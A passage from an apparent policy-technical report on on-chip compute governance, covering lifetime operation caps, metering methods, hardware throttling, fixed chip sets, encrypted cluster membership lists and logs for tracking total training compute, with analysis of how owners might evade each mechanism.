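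The enclosure must also rarely raise a false alarm. If each enclosure did so once in 100 years, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, and each could destroy a working accelerator. Enclosing a whole rack would reduce the number of enclosures and simplify the design, but technicians could not open it for repairs. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 98% chance of at least one failure in its first year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. Enclosing a whole rack would also let an attacker who opened the enclosure reach every accelerator inside.

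### Cost and readiness

The published estimates come mostly from people who propose these systems, and they describe planned work.

| Work | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Usage licences added to existing chips by firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version | Petrie |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years, with results usable in 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
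| Open design for a guarantee processor | 10–40 person-years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Complete system from an outside developer | $10–100 million, with deployment in 2–4 years if it is easy to integrate | Petrie and Aarne |
| Guarantee hardware built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years until they displace older chips at the frontier | Petrie and Aarne |

The last range combines the one to four years needed to change the leading designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. In April 2026, Ansari rated attestation based on existing commercial features as "near-term", but judged that a version able to resist a state with physical access still needed research and development.

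A chip acting alone would need a tamper-responsive enclosure, but the table has no row for this. Petrie and Aarne leave the enclosure out of their main plan and suggest that governments with access to classified work on hardware security may be better able to judge whether it is feasible. Ansari cites only a general estimate from Petrie and colleagues that a high standard of physical security "could take several years".

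## Counting operations and capping a chip's lifetime work

A chip that runs only approved firmware can enforce a lifetime cap by doing a fixed amount of work and then stopping for good. This is a local rule, like the cap on clock cycles described earlier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes caps on operations among the tools for a worldwide pause on large training runs. Under this proposal, the chip would monitor its own operations and shut down automatically at a preset limit.

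### How a lifetime counter works

To enforce a cap on its lifetime work, a chip must count its operations, store the total, compare it with the limit and act when the total reaches the limit. A 64-bit counter would be too small, because an H100 performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would overflow it in less than 13 hours and the count would start again from zero. Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes for each chip's operation count, which is enough for almost 8 × 10^28 operations.

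The chip's fast working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a total kept only there would reset to zero at every restart. Flash memory keeps its contents, but writing to it is slow and gradually wears it out. Saving the total after every one-millisecond multiplication would take about 95 billion writes in three years, while saving it hourly would take about 26,000. O'Gara and colleagues suggest hourly saves as a compromise, together with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest total when the power fails.

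Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power every 59 minutes and the chip would never record any work. The chip can prevent this by adding an hour's work to the stored total each time it starts. An honest owner then loses up to an hour's allowance at each restart, but no owner can gain allowance by restarting the chip.

An owner might also attack the stored total. If it sits in ordinary flash, the owner can copy it while the chip is new and write the copy back later. A digital signature on the record does not help, because the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie discusses the same problem for a chip's record of used licences and suggests storing the record in spare fuses, of which a chip might have only tens or hundreds. With 100 fuses, each would stand for 11 days of a three-year life. If the chip burned a fuse at the start of each 11-day block, the owner could not avoid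 the count by cutting power, but every restart would use up a new block unless other protected memory tracked the time within the current one. O'Gara and colleagues instead suggest standard flash inside a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply to guard against deliberate voltage disturbances.

In Petrie's licence design, the chip counts down from the number in the licence, for example 10^15 clock cycles, which last about six days at the H100's assumed clock rate. The chip loses any remaining allowance when it is switched off and needs another licence to start again. A chip with a lifetime cap would not get another licence, so under this design it would stop working permanently the first time it lost power.

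The firmware can enforce the limit accurately without checking the count often. If it checks once a second, an H100 can overshoot by at most 2 × 10^15 operations, which is tiny beside a cap of 10^22. But Petrie warns that an owner might find a way to use the chip without triggering the check, and suggests tying it to operations that happen often and are difficult to disable. In the hardware design with thousands of security blocks that Ansari describes, each block has its own allowance and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, so an owner would have to defeat many blocks to keep the chip working.

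### What to count

The legal thresholds are set in operations, so the reading from a meter that counts operations can be compared with them directly. Petrie and Aarne mention three ways to get the count: hardware counters, a scan of the programs the chip runs, or an estimate from power use.

A meter must cover every kind of arithmetic. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter formats are less precise but faster. They also have separate circuits for integers and for floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit integer operations per second as 16-bit floating-point ones, so an owner could do a lot of uncounted work if the meter ignored integers. The RAND paper's list of what to meter, which O'Gara and colleagues adapt, therefore has separate entries for the two kinds of circuit.

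Number formats cause more trouble for a meter that counts clock cycles. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the top speeds of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, as 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The same number of cycles can therefore yield 32 times as many operations in the fastest format as in the slowest. Actual programs may gain less from a shorter format. In the paper's tests, the chip reached 247 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 308 trillion with 8-bit integers, a gain of about a quarter.

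Petrie nevertheless chose cycles for the licensing design. They are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, which makes a regulation simple to write, and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably also has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. Petrie's aim was to switch chips on or off, which does not require a precise count of their arithmetic. A lifetime cap on cycles would likewise limit hours of use.

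Comparing the clocks deters tampering only if a mismatch leads to a penalty. Petrie suggests that the chip discard the rest of its current licence. With a lifetime cap, the equivalent penalty would be to disable the chip permanently, so a false alarm would do much more harm.

Energy use could also serve as a measure of how many operations a chip has done, because every operation uses some energy. Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation on an A100 for 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one kilowatt-hour could power anything from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations. Number format mattered most, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9, and their location in memory by only 4%. For 16-bit numbers alone, the range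 was only 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules.

The operations that used the least energy in these tests multiplied 8-bit zeros, which produces nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues ran parts of a real language model, mostly in 8-bit integers, each operation added 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules. A designer who wants a firm limit on operations has to base the energy cap on the lowest energy per operation, and that cap would stop the language model after less than a third of the intended number of operations. An energy meter also counts energy used during idle time, when the A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts.

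Memory traffic is the least suitable of these meters. When a chip multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers, it can perform about 2,700 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory. When it generates text for a single user, it performs one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte weight it reads, or one operation per byte. A cap on bytes would therefore allow thousands of times fewer operations for generating text this way than for the large multiplications typical of training. Al Ramiah and colleagues think measures involving memory operations could inform secondary checks, but are too complex and variable to serve as a clear threshold.

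### How much work one chip can do

Three years, the working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an accelerator, is about 94.6 million seconds. An H100 that runs for all of that time at 40% utilization, with 16-bit numbers, performs:

4 × 10^14 operations per second × 9.46 × 10^7 seconds = 3.8 × 10^22 operations

This is less than 0.4% of 10^25. The table shows how long an H100 would take to reach four possible caps, at this speed and at its top speed with 8-bit numbers.

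| Lifetime cap (operations) | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 8-bit numbers, top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 29 days | 6 days |
| 10^22 | 289 days | 58 days |
| 3.8 × 10^22 | 3 years | 222 days |
| 10^25 | about 790 years | about 160 years |

Writing the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations into every chip would have no effect, because each chip would be obsolete long before it reached the limit. Even an H100 doing 8-bit work non-stop at top speed for three years would perform only 1.9 × 10^23 operations. At that speed, it could in principle reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 in about 19 months, but at the more realistic speed it would need almost eight years.

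A lifetime cap thus limits a chip's total work, not the size of any model. Lowering the cap does not change this, and it makes the chip less useful. In the earlier example of a frontier training run, 100,000 chips performed 10^26 operations in 29 days, or 10^21 each. Only a cap below 10^21 would keep a chip from contributing that much. But an owner who never trained a large model would then also lose the chip after a month, losing 97% of the work it could have done in three years. A cap of 10^22 would still block 74% of that work, yet let the chip take part in ten such runs.

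A lifetime cap does not control the pace of work either. An owner could keep chips in storage for two years and then run them at full speed with their whole allowance intact. Petrie and Aarne point out that under a cycle-based licence, an operator could similarly save up usage time by secretly leaving a chip idle. They suggest usage reports as a remedy, but someone outside has to receive them.

### Stopping or slowing the chip

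The simplest action when a chip reaches its limit is to stop it. In a large cluster, a chip that stops without warning can hold up others waiting for its results, so owners would need to see the remaining allowance beforehand. O'Gara and colleagues also consider gentler actions: slowing the whole chip or restricting a single function, such as memory transfers.

The RAND paper's licensing scheme, as Ansari summarizes it, would reduce a chip to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. The paper likens the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee. An H100 that slowed to 1% after reaching a cap of 3.8 × 10^22 operations would add only 3.8 × 10^20 over another three years. The chip would still be fast enough for the owner to retrieve data or diagnose a fault.

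*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes more selective mechanisms, meant to slow down an AI system that may be acting dangerously without shutting down everything else on the chip. The signal to slow down comes from a trusted authority or from an on-chip detector that does not yet exist. A lifetime counter could supply the signal instead.

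Their designs restrict access to memory on the chip, such as the L2 cache, which serves all of the chip's processing blocks, and the smaller "shared memory" inside each block. Ma and colleagues simulated an A100 running language models and tested each control at several strengths. The effects differed between reading a prompt, which involves large matrix multiplications, and writing an answer one piece at a time, which depends more on how quickly data arrive.

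| Control at its strongest setting | Loss of speed, reading a prompt | Loss of speed, writing an answer | Added one-bit storage circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one-eighth of the L2 cache available | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache sends data one-eighth as often | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| One-eighth of the access to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None |
| L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |

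No single control slowed both kinds of work by more than a fifth, so a designer would have to combine at least two to slow both further. The three that affect prompts took full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or at most about 57 microseconds. Ma and colleagues also tested the controls on six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific computing and graphics. Most slowed far less than the language models did, though restricting shared memory also slowed a physics simulation a lot, and switching off some of the processing blocks slowed nearly every program.

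A chip with such a brake could still do other work after using up its AI allowance. But these results come from simulations of one older chip, and the study tested only the running of finished models, not training. Training also relies on large matrix multiplications, so the controls that slow the reading of prompts would probably slow it too. Ma and colleagues argue that owners could gain little by rewriting their programs, because the standard software used in the study already adapts to the available resources.

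A chip that loses 80% of its speed can also keep running at a fifth of its former speed for as long as it lasts. Over a second three-year period, an H100 slowed this way would add about 7.6 × 10^21 operations. A designer who wanted both a gradual shutdown and a fixed cap on total operations could set two limits. For example, if an H100 slowed to a fifth of its speed at 3 × 10^22 operations and halted at 3.8 × 10^22, its owner would have about three years between the two.

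### How ready the parts are

Many of the components already exist. According to the RAND paper, H100s have counters for operations, and O'Gara and colleagues note that ordinary products use monotonic counters and protected memory. But manufacturers built the performance counters for debugging and tuning, and designed the other components to resist different attackers. O'Gara and colleagues call for rigorous tests of how well all these components would withstand an owner trying to defeat them.

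In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect caps on operations to need several years of research, because the robust version depends on a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari adds that no published work shows how much such a processor would slow the accelerator if all data had to pass through it. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing the enclosed design for international agreements.

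In late 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant connections and trustworthy monitoring firmware needed to rely on a chip's own readings did not yet exist. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) infers activity from timing and memory measurements that require no trusted firmware. These measurements give statistical signs that a chip is busy, which could help an inspector, but a lifetime cap needs a running total that never undercounts the chip's work.

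### One long project or many short ones

A chip can perform the same number of operations on one large model as on many small ones, so a lifetime cap stops both. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that a developer could split a large training run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap. They conclude that caps would need support from checks across many chips, and possibly from limits on cluster size.

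A counter that reset with each job would not solve this problem, because the chip would have to distinguish fresh data from a half-trained model from an earlier job when it loads its starting numbers. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could hide earlier results in what looks like ordinary outside data.

A cap is more useful when chips fall into the wrong hands, because it works without anyone knowing where they are or what their new owner intends. If smugglers obtain 1,000 H100s, each with half of its allowance of 3.8 × 10^22 operations left, the chips can do at most 1.9 × 10^25 more operations in total, however the smugglers divide the work. A cap would also limit a government that seizes a foreign company's data center.

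This bound is loose, since 1.9 × 10^25 is almost twice the EU's threshold and the chips would run for another 18 months at 40% utilization. A smaller lifetime allowance would tighten it, but would also limit every honest buyer, because the manufacturer cannot tell in advance which chips will be stolen. Petrie's refillable licences avoid this conflict. With the example licence of 10^15 cycles, a stolen chip would stop within about a week unless the thieves also had unused licences for it. An honest owner could keep using the chip for as long as the issuer sent new licences.

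## Judging and limiting cluster size through the interconnect

A lifetime cap applies equally to one large training run and many small jobs, but the chips in a large run must constantly exchange data. Limiting how many chips can connect would therefore restrict large runs without affecting an owner who works on a single server. The reporting rule for large clusters in the revoked US executive order depended partly on the speed of their connections. A chip can measure the speed of its own links, but it cannot directly count the chips beyond them.

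### What the links reveal

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators that exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's short, fast links, and through switches that pass data between links. Each accelerator has its own network card for traffic to other racks. Nvidia's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes a layout in which the card splits this traffic between two separate networks, so that the accelerator stays connected if one fails. The accelerator gets no information about the split and detects only that all of its traffic to other racks goes through the card.

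Each of the two networks has room for 1,024 connections, enough for 14 full racks. Adding a fourteenth rack to thirteen others changes nothing at the ports of the chips already there. The newer Vera Rubin rack also holds 72 accelerators, and Converge Digest reports that Nvidia's largest standard configuration joins eight of these racks into a system of 576.

Other devices also have limited information about the cluster. According to O'Gara and colleagues, network cards and switches receive information only about the devices connected directly to them. A server's ordinary processor can list its local connections but may lack the layout of the whole cluster. Cluster management software has much of this information, but the owner controls it and could make it report eight chips when there are 8,000. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that such software could enforce a limit that owners couldn't easily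 bypass. Data centers also mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools.

### Why a limit on neighbours fails

A chip can count its direct neighbours, so a designer might try to keep clusters small by allowing each chip only two. Suppose an owner connects four chips in a ring:

1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – back to 1

To add a fifth chip, the owner removes the link between chips 4 and 1 and connects chip 5 to both. Chips 1, 4 and 5 then have two neighbours each. The owner can repeat this step to grow the ring to any length while every chip stays within the limit.

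Rings are also useful for training. When chips process different data, each one calculates its own adjustments to the model's weights, called gradients, and the chips must average them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, mention a common method called ring all-reduce. With *n* chips in the ring, each chip divides its gradients into *n* parts. For *n* − 1 steps, the chips pass parts around the ring and add their own values. For another *n* − 1 steps, they pass the finished sums around. Each step moves one part, so:

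data sent by each chip = 2 × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n* × size of the gradients

The table applies this to 10 gigabytes of gradients.

| Chips in the ring | Neighbours of each chip | Data sent by each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 15.0 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 17.5 GB |
| 72 | 2 | 19.7 GB |
| 100,000 | 2 | 20.0 GB |

Traffic volume thus reveals little about the size of a large ring. The amounts for 72 and 100,000 chips differ by 1.4%, and an owner could hide the difference by sending some meaningless data.

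A ring of 100,000 chips is slow because it needs almost 200,000 steps for each average. At an assumed five microseconds per step, the delays alone add about a second to each average. If the limit is three neighbours instead of two, the owner can build a branching tree, in which data from the central chip reaches 100,000 others within 16 steps. Only a limit of one neighbour would keep clusters small, by restricting them to pairs.

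An ordinary storage server could send a chip working alone any data that a chip in a cluster of 100,000 receives. The two chips would have identical measurements, so a local rule must treat them alike. Chips can rule out the storage server by requiring proof that each neighbour is a genuine accelerator, but this proof doesn't show what else the neighbour is connected to.

### Why a closed membership list works

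Now suppose the factory gives eight chips the same list, which names those eight, and each chip exchanges data only with chips on the list. Data that starts on one of them can never leave the group, even if it is relayed many times, because every chip that receives it has the same list. The cluster therefore cannot grow beyond eight, however the owner arranges the cables, and no chip has to work out the layout.

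All the members must have the same list. If each chip had its own list of two partners, the owner could build the ring again. A chip cannot detect this mistake from its own list, so whoever writes the lists has to prevent it. The argument also assumes that every member follows the rule and that each identity belongs to only one chip. If an owner extracted a chip's private key and copied it into other devices, those devices could all claim the same place on the list.

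The rule relies on a partner's proof of identity, which is peer information, so it is not strictly local. But the list is factory data, so the rule needs nothing from a regulator or manufacturer after delivery.

### Fixed sets

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a hardware version of this idea called the "fixed set." As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorizes each one in advance to connect only with the others in that pod. The chips exchange data at full speed within the pod, but the pod's connection to anything else is very slow, so it is difficult to combine pods for a large training run. The chips also check for unauthorized changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

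The pod's outside connection cannot be closed completely, because the pod has to receive data and send out results. But a chip can enforce a speed limit on a given port without outside information, by counting the bytes that pass through and comparing the total with the time elapsed on its clock.

The limit must cover every route by which data can leave the pod. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other accelerators over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection to the server's ordinary processor. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could send data through that processor to accelerators in other pods. This route is about seven times slower than NVLink, and they suggest adding a delay to PCIe to deter its use further. A delay mainly slows programs that exchange many small messages. A limit on bytes per second would also restrict large transfers,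 but models and data would take longer to load.

### How slow the outside connection must be

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculate an example of such a limit. They would apply it with special network equipment around existing chips, and inspectors and cameras would check that equipment. Their pod contains 128 H100s, and its connection to the outside carries only one megabit per second in each direction, compared with 400 gigabits per second for a standard fast connection.

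The calculation uses Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, its gradients take up about 810 gigabytes. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so if several pods trained the model together in the usual way, each would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second. A pod that runs the finished model exchanges only text with the outside. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 chips could read 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than the training traffic.

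Scher and Thiergart set their limit much closer to the text figure because some training methods need far less communication. They allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They then set the limit about 100 times lower, so that even training with these methods would take roughly 100 times as long.

An owner could instead put different layers of one model on different pods, with each pod passing its intermediate results to the next. In Scher and Thiergart's example, these results take up 10 kilobytes per token, so only 12.5 tokens per second can pass between pods. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second. Even if the owner compressed the results 100-fold, training Llama this way would be about 2,000 times slower.

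The limit also slows permitted work, since loading the 405-billion-weight model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally opens a window for fast transfers, for instance once every 48 hours. A chip with a reliable clock could also open this window by itself. But a window long enough to load a whole model is also long enough for pods to exchange their weights, so the rule would work only if training goes poorly when exchanges are two days apart.

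Images and video are another difficulty. A one-megabyte image would take eight seconds to leave the pod, so its 128 chips could deliver at most 10,800 such images a day. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving some pods faster connections and closer oversight for this work. They also consider putting each pod in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, since a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone might carry enough data for a distributed training run.

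Scher and Thiergart describe their numbers as illustrative. They rate the approach as highly feasible within two years if the limits are placed in network equipment outside the chips, which inspectors can check. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect that data centers could install slow cables or separate their pods fairly quickly, but think that limits in the chip would probably need several years of research. Slowing the connections of whole computing sites is less promising, because determined and capable developers could evade such limits too easily, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

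A fixed set also blocks every permitted job that needs more chips than the set contains. This may matter little for running finished models. According to NVIDIA, a single tray of a GB300 NVL72 rack can hold a model with 1.92 trillion four-bit weights. But a fixed set would block a climate simulation designed for thousands of accelerators, as well as a frontier training run by a developer that meets all of its legal duties.

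### Replacing failed chips

Chips and network equipment in large clusters fail regularly. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a set of 72 chips would have about 62 still working after three years without replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question for fixed sets.

The manufacturer could include spare chips from the start. A set of 84 would have an average of 72 working chips after three years, but the owner could use all 84 at first, so the real limit would be 84. Petrie and Aarne note that spares are simpler to use in a system like NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in the grids of Google's AI chips, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

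A signed update to the list would allow replacements without spares, but the update is outside information and makes fraud possible. Suppose an owner falsely reports that chip 17 has failed and receives a replacement. If the owner delivers the new list to only half of the set, that half accepts the replacement and the other half still accepts chip 17. The set now has 73 working chips, and the owner can add more the same way.

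To avoid sending the chips an updated list, the manufacturer could list the keys of 84 chips at the factory but deliver only 72. It would keep the other 12 as spares and release one whenever the owner returned a failed chip. Someone would still have to store the spares and check the returns.

### Adjustable caps

In the second design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, which has no fixed pod, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks other chips' identities before exchanging data with them. A cap limits how many chips each one may communicate with, and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change it. The chips check the cap periodically and restrict or shut down their connections if the authority has lowered it.

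This design could fit current laws better than a fixed set, because the authority could permit a large cluster for a developer that has met its duties. But if each chip counts only its own partners, the cap limits only its direct connections, and an owner can get around it by connecting many chips in a ring. To limit the whole cluster, the authority would have to sign a common membership list, or the chips would have to maintain one jointly.

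Chips could do this without an authority. Each would start as a group of one. Before connecting, two groups would combine their membership lists, and they would connect only if the total was within a limit set at the factory. However, if groups can separate and form again, the owner can carry a half-trained model from one group to the next. Making membership permanent would prevent that, but the group would then be a fixed set chosen by the owner instead of by the manufacturer.

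The owner could block a message that lowers the cap, just as they could block an order to stop, so it is safer to set a low cap at the factory and grant higher caps that expire. Each permission would need an expiry date or a serial number so that the owner could not reuse an old one. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether an authority could adjust the cap remotely without creating weaknesses that even moderately resourced attackers could exploit.

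### Forming an encrypted cluster

Either design can use encryption to enforce its list. If a chip encrypts everything it sends and gives the key only to listed partners, other devices can connect to the cable but cannot use the data. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure for setting up such a cluster, in which a guarantee processor next to each accelerator handles the keys:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, using their identity numbers.
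2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the chips to which its accelerator will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either (a) from an outside authority, together with a certificate of approval, or (b) from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
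6. Each recipient decrypts the session key with its own private key and can check that it has approval to communicate with the sender.
7. The recipients load the session keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Public-key encryption lets chips exchange secrets over an open network, but it is slow. The chips therefore use it only to share the session keys, which a much faster encryption method uses.

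Under option 3a, the authority learns which chips will work together before they start, and it can refuse the request or limit the chips' time and bandwidth. It can also combine requests from all the chips, so it would notice a ring of 100,000 chips even though each one asked for only two partners. The drawback is that the cluster cannot start without the authority.

Option 3b needs no contact with anyone, but whether it limits the cluster depends on which chips the table lists. A table of all the chips that a manufacturer has made lets a chip confirm that a partner is genuine, but the operator can still connect any number of genuine chips. To restrict the cluster to a fixed set, the factory would give each chip only the keys of the chips in its set. Petrie and Aarne have the full table in mind for international agreements. They suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing process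 publish its own table, so that others can compare them.

Each chip in this procedure uses one session key for all of its recipients, because AI programs often send the same data to many chips. A fully connected rack of 72 chips therefore needs 72 session keys, rather than the 2,556 it would need with a separate key for each pair. But an attacker who compromises one chip can read and imitate the transmissions of every chip whose session key that chip holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past transmissions with their private keys, which would expose the imitations but not stop the attacker from reading.

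Some switches also do arithmetic on the data that passes through them, such as adding up gradients. These switches would have to decrypt the data first, so each would need its own guarantee processor and a place on the list.

### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. They assume that AES, a standard encryption method, needs about 50 operations per byte, and that checking the data's authenticity adds half as much again. At 900 gigabytes per second:

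900 × 10^9 bytes × 75 operations ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations) ≈ 3.4%

The same calculation gives about 0.5% for PCIe traffic and 11% for all traffic to and from the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne call the calculation an order-of-magnitude estimate, and circuits designed for encryption could be more efficient. Delay need not be a problem, because such circuits can do most of the computation before the data arrive.

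The H100 has encryption circuits for PCIe but probably lacks them for NVLink. When several Hopper accelerators (the H100's generation) work together in confidential computing mode, a component called the copy engine has to encrypt and decrypt the NVLink traffic, which NVIDIA says can slow some programs. NVIDIA therefore offers a faster mode, for systems with eight H100s or H200s and four switches, that leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. According to NVIDIA, software in this mode collects evidence from every accelerator and switch and checks that they are connected as expected. The user starts this check and receives the result, so it protects the user's data without restricting the user.

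Newer hardware may remove much of the overhead. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts all the connections among its 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, including the whole NVLink network. Nvidia added the encryption to protect customers' models and data. A cluster limit could use the same kind of circuits, but the keys would have to be assigned according to a list that the owner could not change.

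O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip without the circuits could send authentication challenges at random times to the devices it is connected to, which would be cheaper but less secure. A device not on the list could still read unencrypted data on the cable.

### Bridges between sets

A closed list works only if every device on it complies. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who compromises a few devices could use them to carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to be separate. The other chips would still follow their rules. Encryption would not prevent this, because the compromised chip is an approved recipient and can decrypt the data before passing it on.

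An owner with 100,000 chips in sets of 128 would have 782 sets. One compromised chip per set, or 0.8% of the total, could be enough to link them. The chips in each set would average their gradients, and the compromised chip would send the result to the other sets and bring back the overall average. An 800-gigabit-per-second network card could transfer the Llama model's 810 gigabytes of gradients in about eight seconds, close to the 6.2 seconds of a normal training step.

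To remove lifetime caps from the same chips, the owner would have to tamper with all 100,000. If each act of tampering cost $10,000, removing the caps would cost $1 billion, while joining the sets would cost only $7.8 million. Slow network equipment outside the chips would make bridging harder, because the owner would have to defeat it as well. Smaller sets would also help, because the owner would need 12,500 bridges if each set had eight chips. But eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to run the Llama model at 16 bits per weight.

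## Why no single chip knows the total compute of a training run

A fixed set limits how many chips can work together quickly, but legal thresholds apply to the total operations used to train a model, however many chips performed them. A chip can count its own operations. To calculate the total, it would also need counts of the operations performed by the other chips and of those that went into the model before it joined.

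### The same record at two scales

Suppose one developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 29 days and another uses 100,000 H100s for the same time. At 40% utilization, each chip performs 10^21 operations in either run, so the totals are 10^24 and 10^26. A limit of 10^25 operations permits the small run and forbids the large one.

If each cluster forms a single ring, a chip can distinguish a run on 1,000 chips from one on 100,000 by counting messages, because averaging the gradients takes 1,998 steps in the small run and 199,998 in the large one. But the owner of the large cluster can divide it into 100 groups of 1,000 and let only one chip in each group exchange data with the other groups. The other 999 chips in each group send as many messages, of the same size, as they would in the small run. The averages they receive combine the work of 100,000 chips but contain the same number of values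 as in the small run. These averages may arrive a fraction of a second later, but a slow switch could cause the same delay.

A chip can receive exactly the same data in a small test as in a large training run. Suppose an engineer has a recording of everything that one position in a large cluster receives, plays it to a new chip on a test bench, and discards the result. The chip performs the same operations as it would have in that position in the cluster. The bench test takes 10^21 operations and the large run takes 10^26, but the chip cannot distinguish the two, so a limit on the total is not a local rule.

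A cloud company can estimate a training run's compute better than a single chip can, because it can see all the chips that a customer rents. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single job, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the job is. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 29 days at 40% utilization cannot have used them to put more than 10^25 operations into one model. However, this bound leaves out work done on other companies' machines and any earlier work on the model.

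### Work done before the chip joined

Developers routinely build on saved models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor trained it further, first mostly on code and then on practical programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from Kimi. By that estimate, perfect meters on all of Cursor's chips would have recorded about three-quarters of the total. If a model with the same split took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, it would exceed a limit of 10^26, but the second company's meters would record only 9 × 10^25.

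A saved model file does not show how much compute went into training it, because its size depends on the number of weights, not the length of training. A developer can also change every number in the file with very little compute. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the middle stage of training for the largest model starts from an average of four saved versions. Averaging four sets of 375 billion weights takes about 1.5 × 10^12 operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train them on 15.1 trillion tokens. The average matches none of the four originals, so a chip that checked it against a list of known models would not find a match.

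Sometimes even the chip's owner doesn't know how much compute went into earlier training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a comment filed in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the company may be unable to find out the original figure. If the company can neither learn nor estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations when the original model is in the upper tier and a third of 10^23 otherwise. A manufacturer could store both thresholds on the chip, but someone would still have to tell the chip which tier the original model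 is in.

### A log with an entry for every source

Developers could simply declare the missing facts, but Petrie and Aarne note that a company with its own data center could claim to use 80% of its compute for running finished models while the whole facility trains one. It could also present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs. They therefore work out a detailed version of the receipts mentioned earlier, in which each guarantee processor keeps a log:

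1. The operator switches the accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session number, sets the count for that session to zero and starts counting the accelerator's operations.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every source that may have influenced the data and a count for each.
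4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sources that are new to it. If it already has a source, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The first step prevents earlier results from staying in memory when the count resets to zero. The chips also need the encrypted links described in the previous section, or an owner could alter a log sent between them.

In symbols, let L(s) be a chip's current count for source *s*, and M(s) the count for that source in an incoming log, with zero for any source that a log does not list. On receipt, the chip applies this update to every source:

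L(s) ← max(L(s), M(s))

The total behind the chip's data is the sum of L(s) over all sources.

In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

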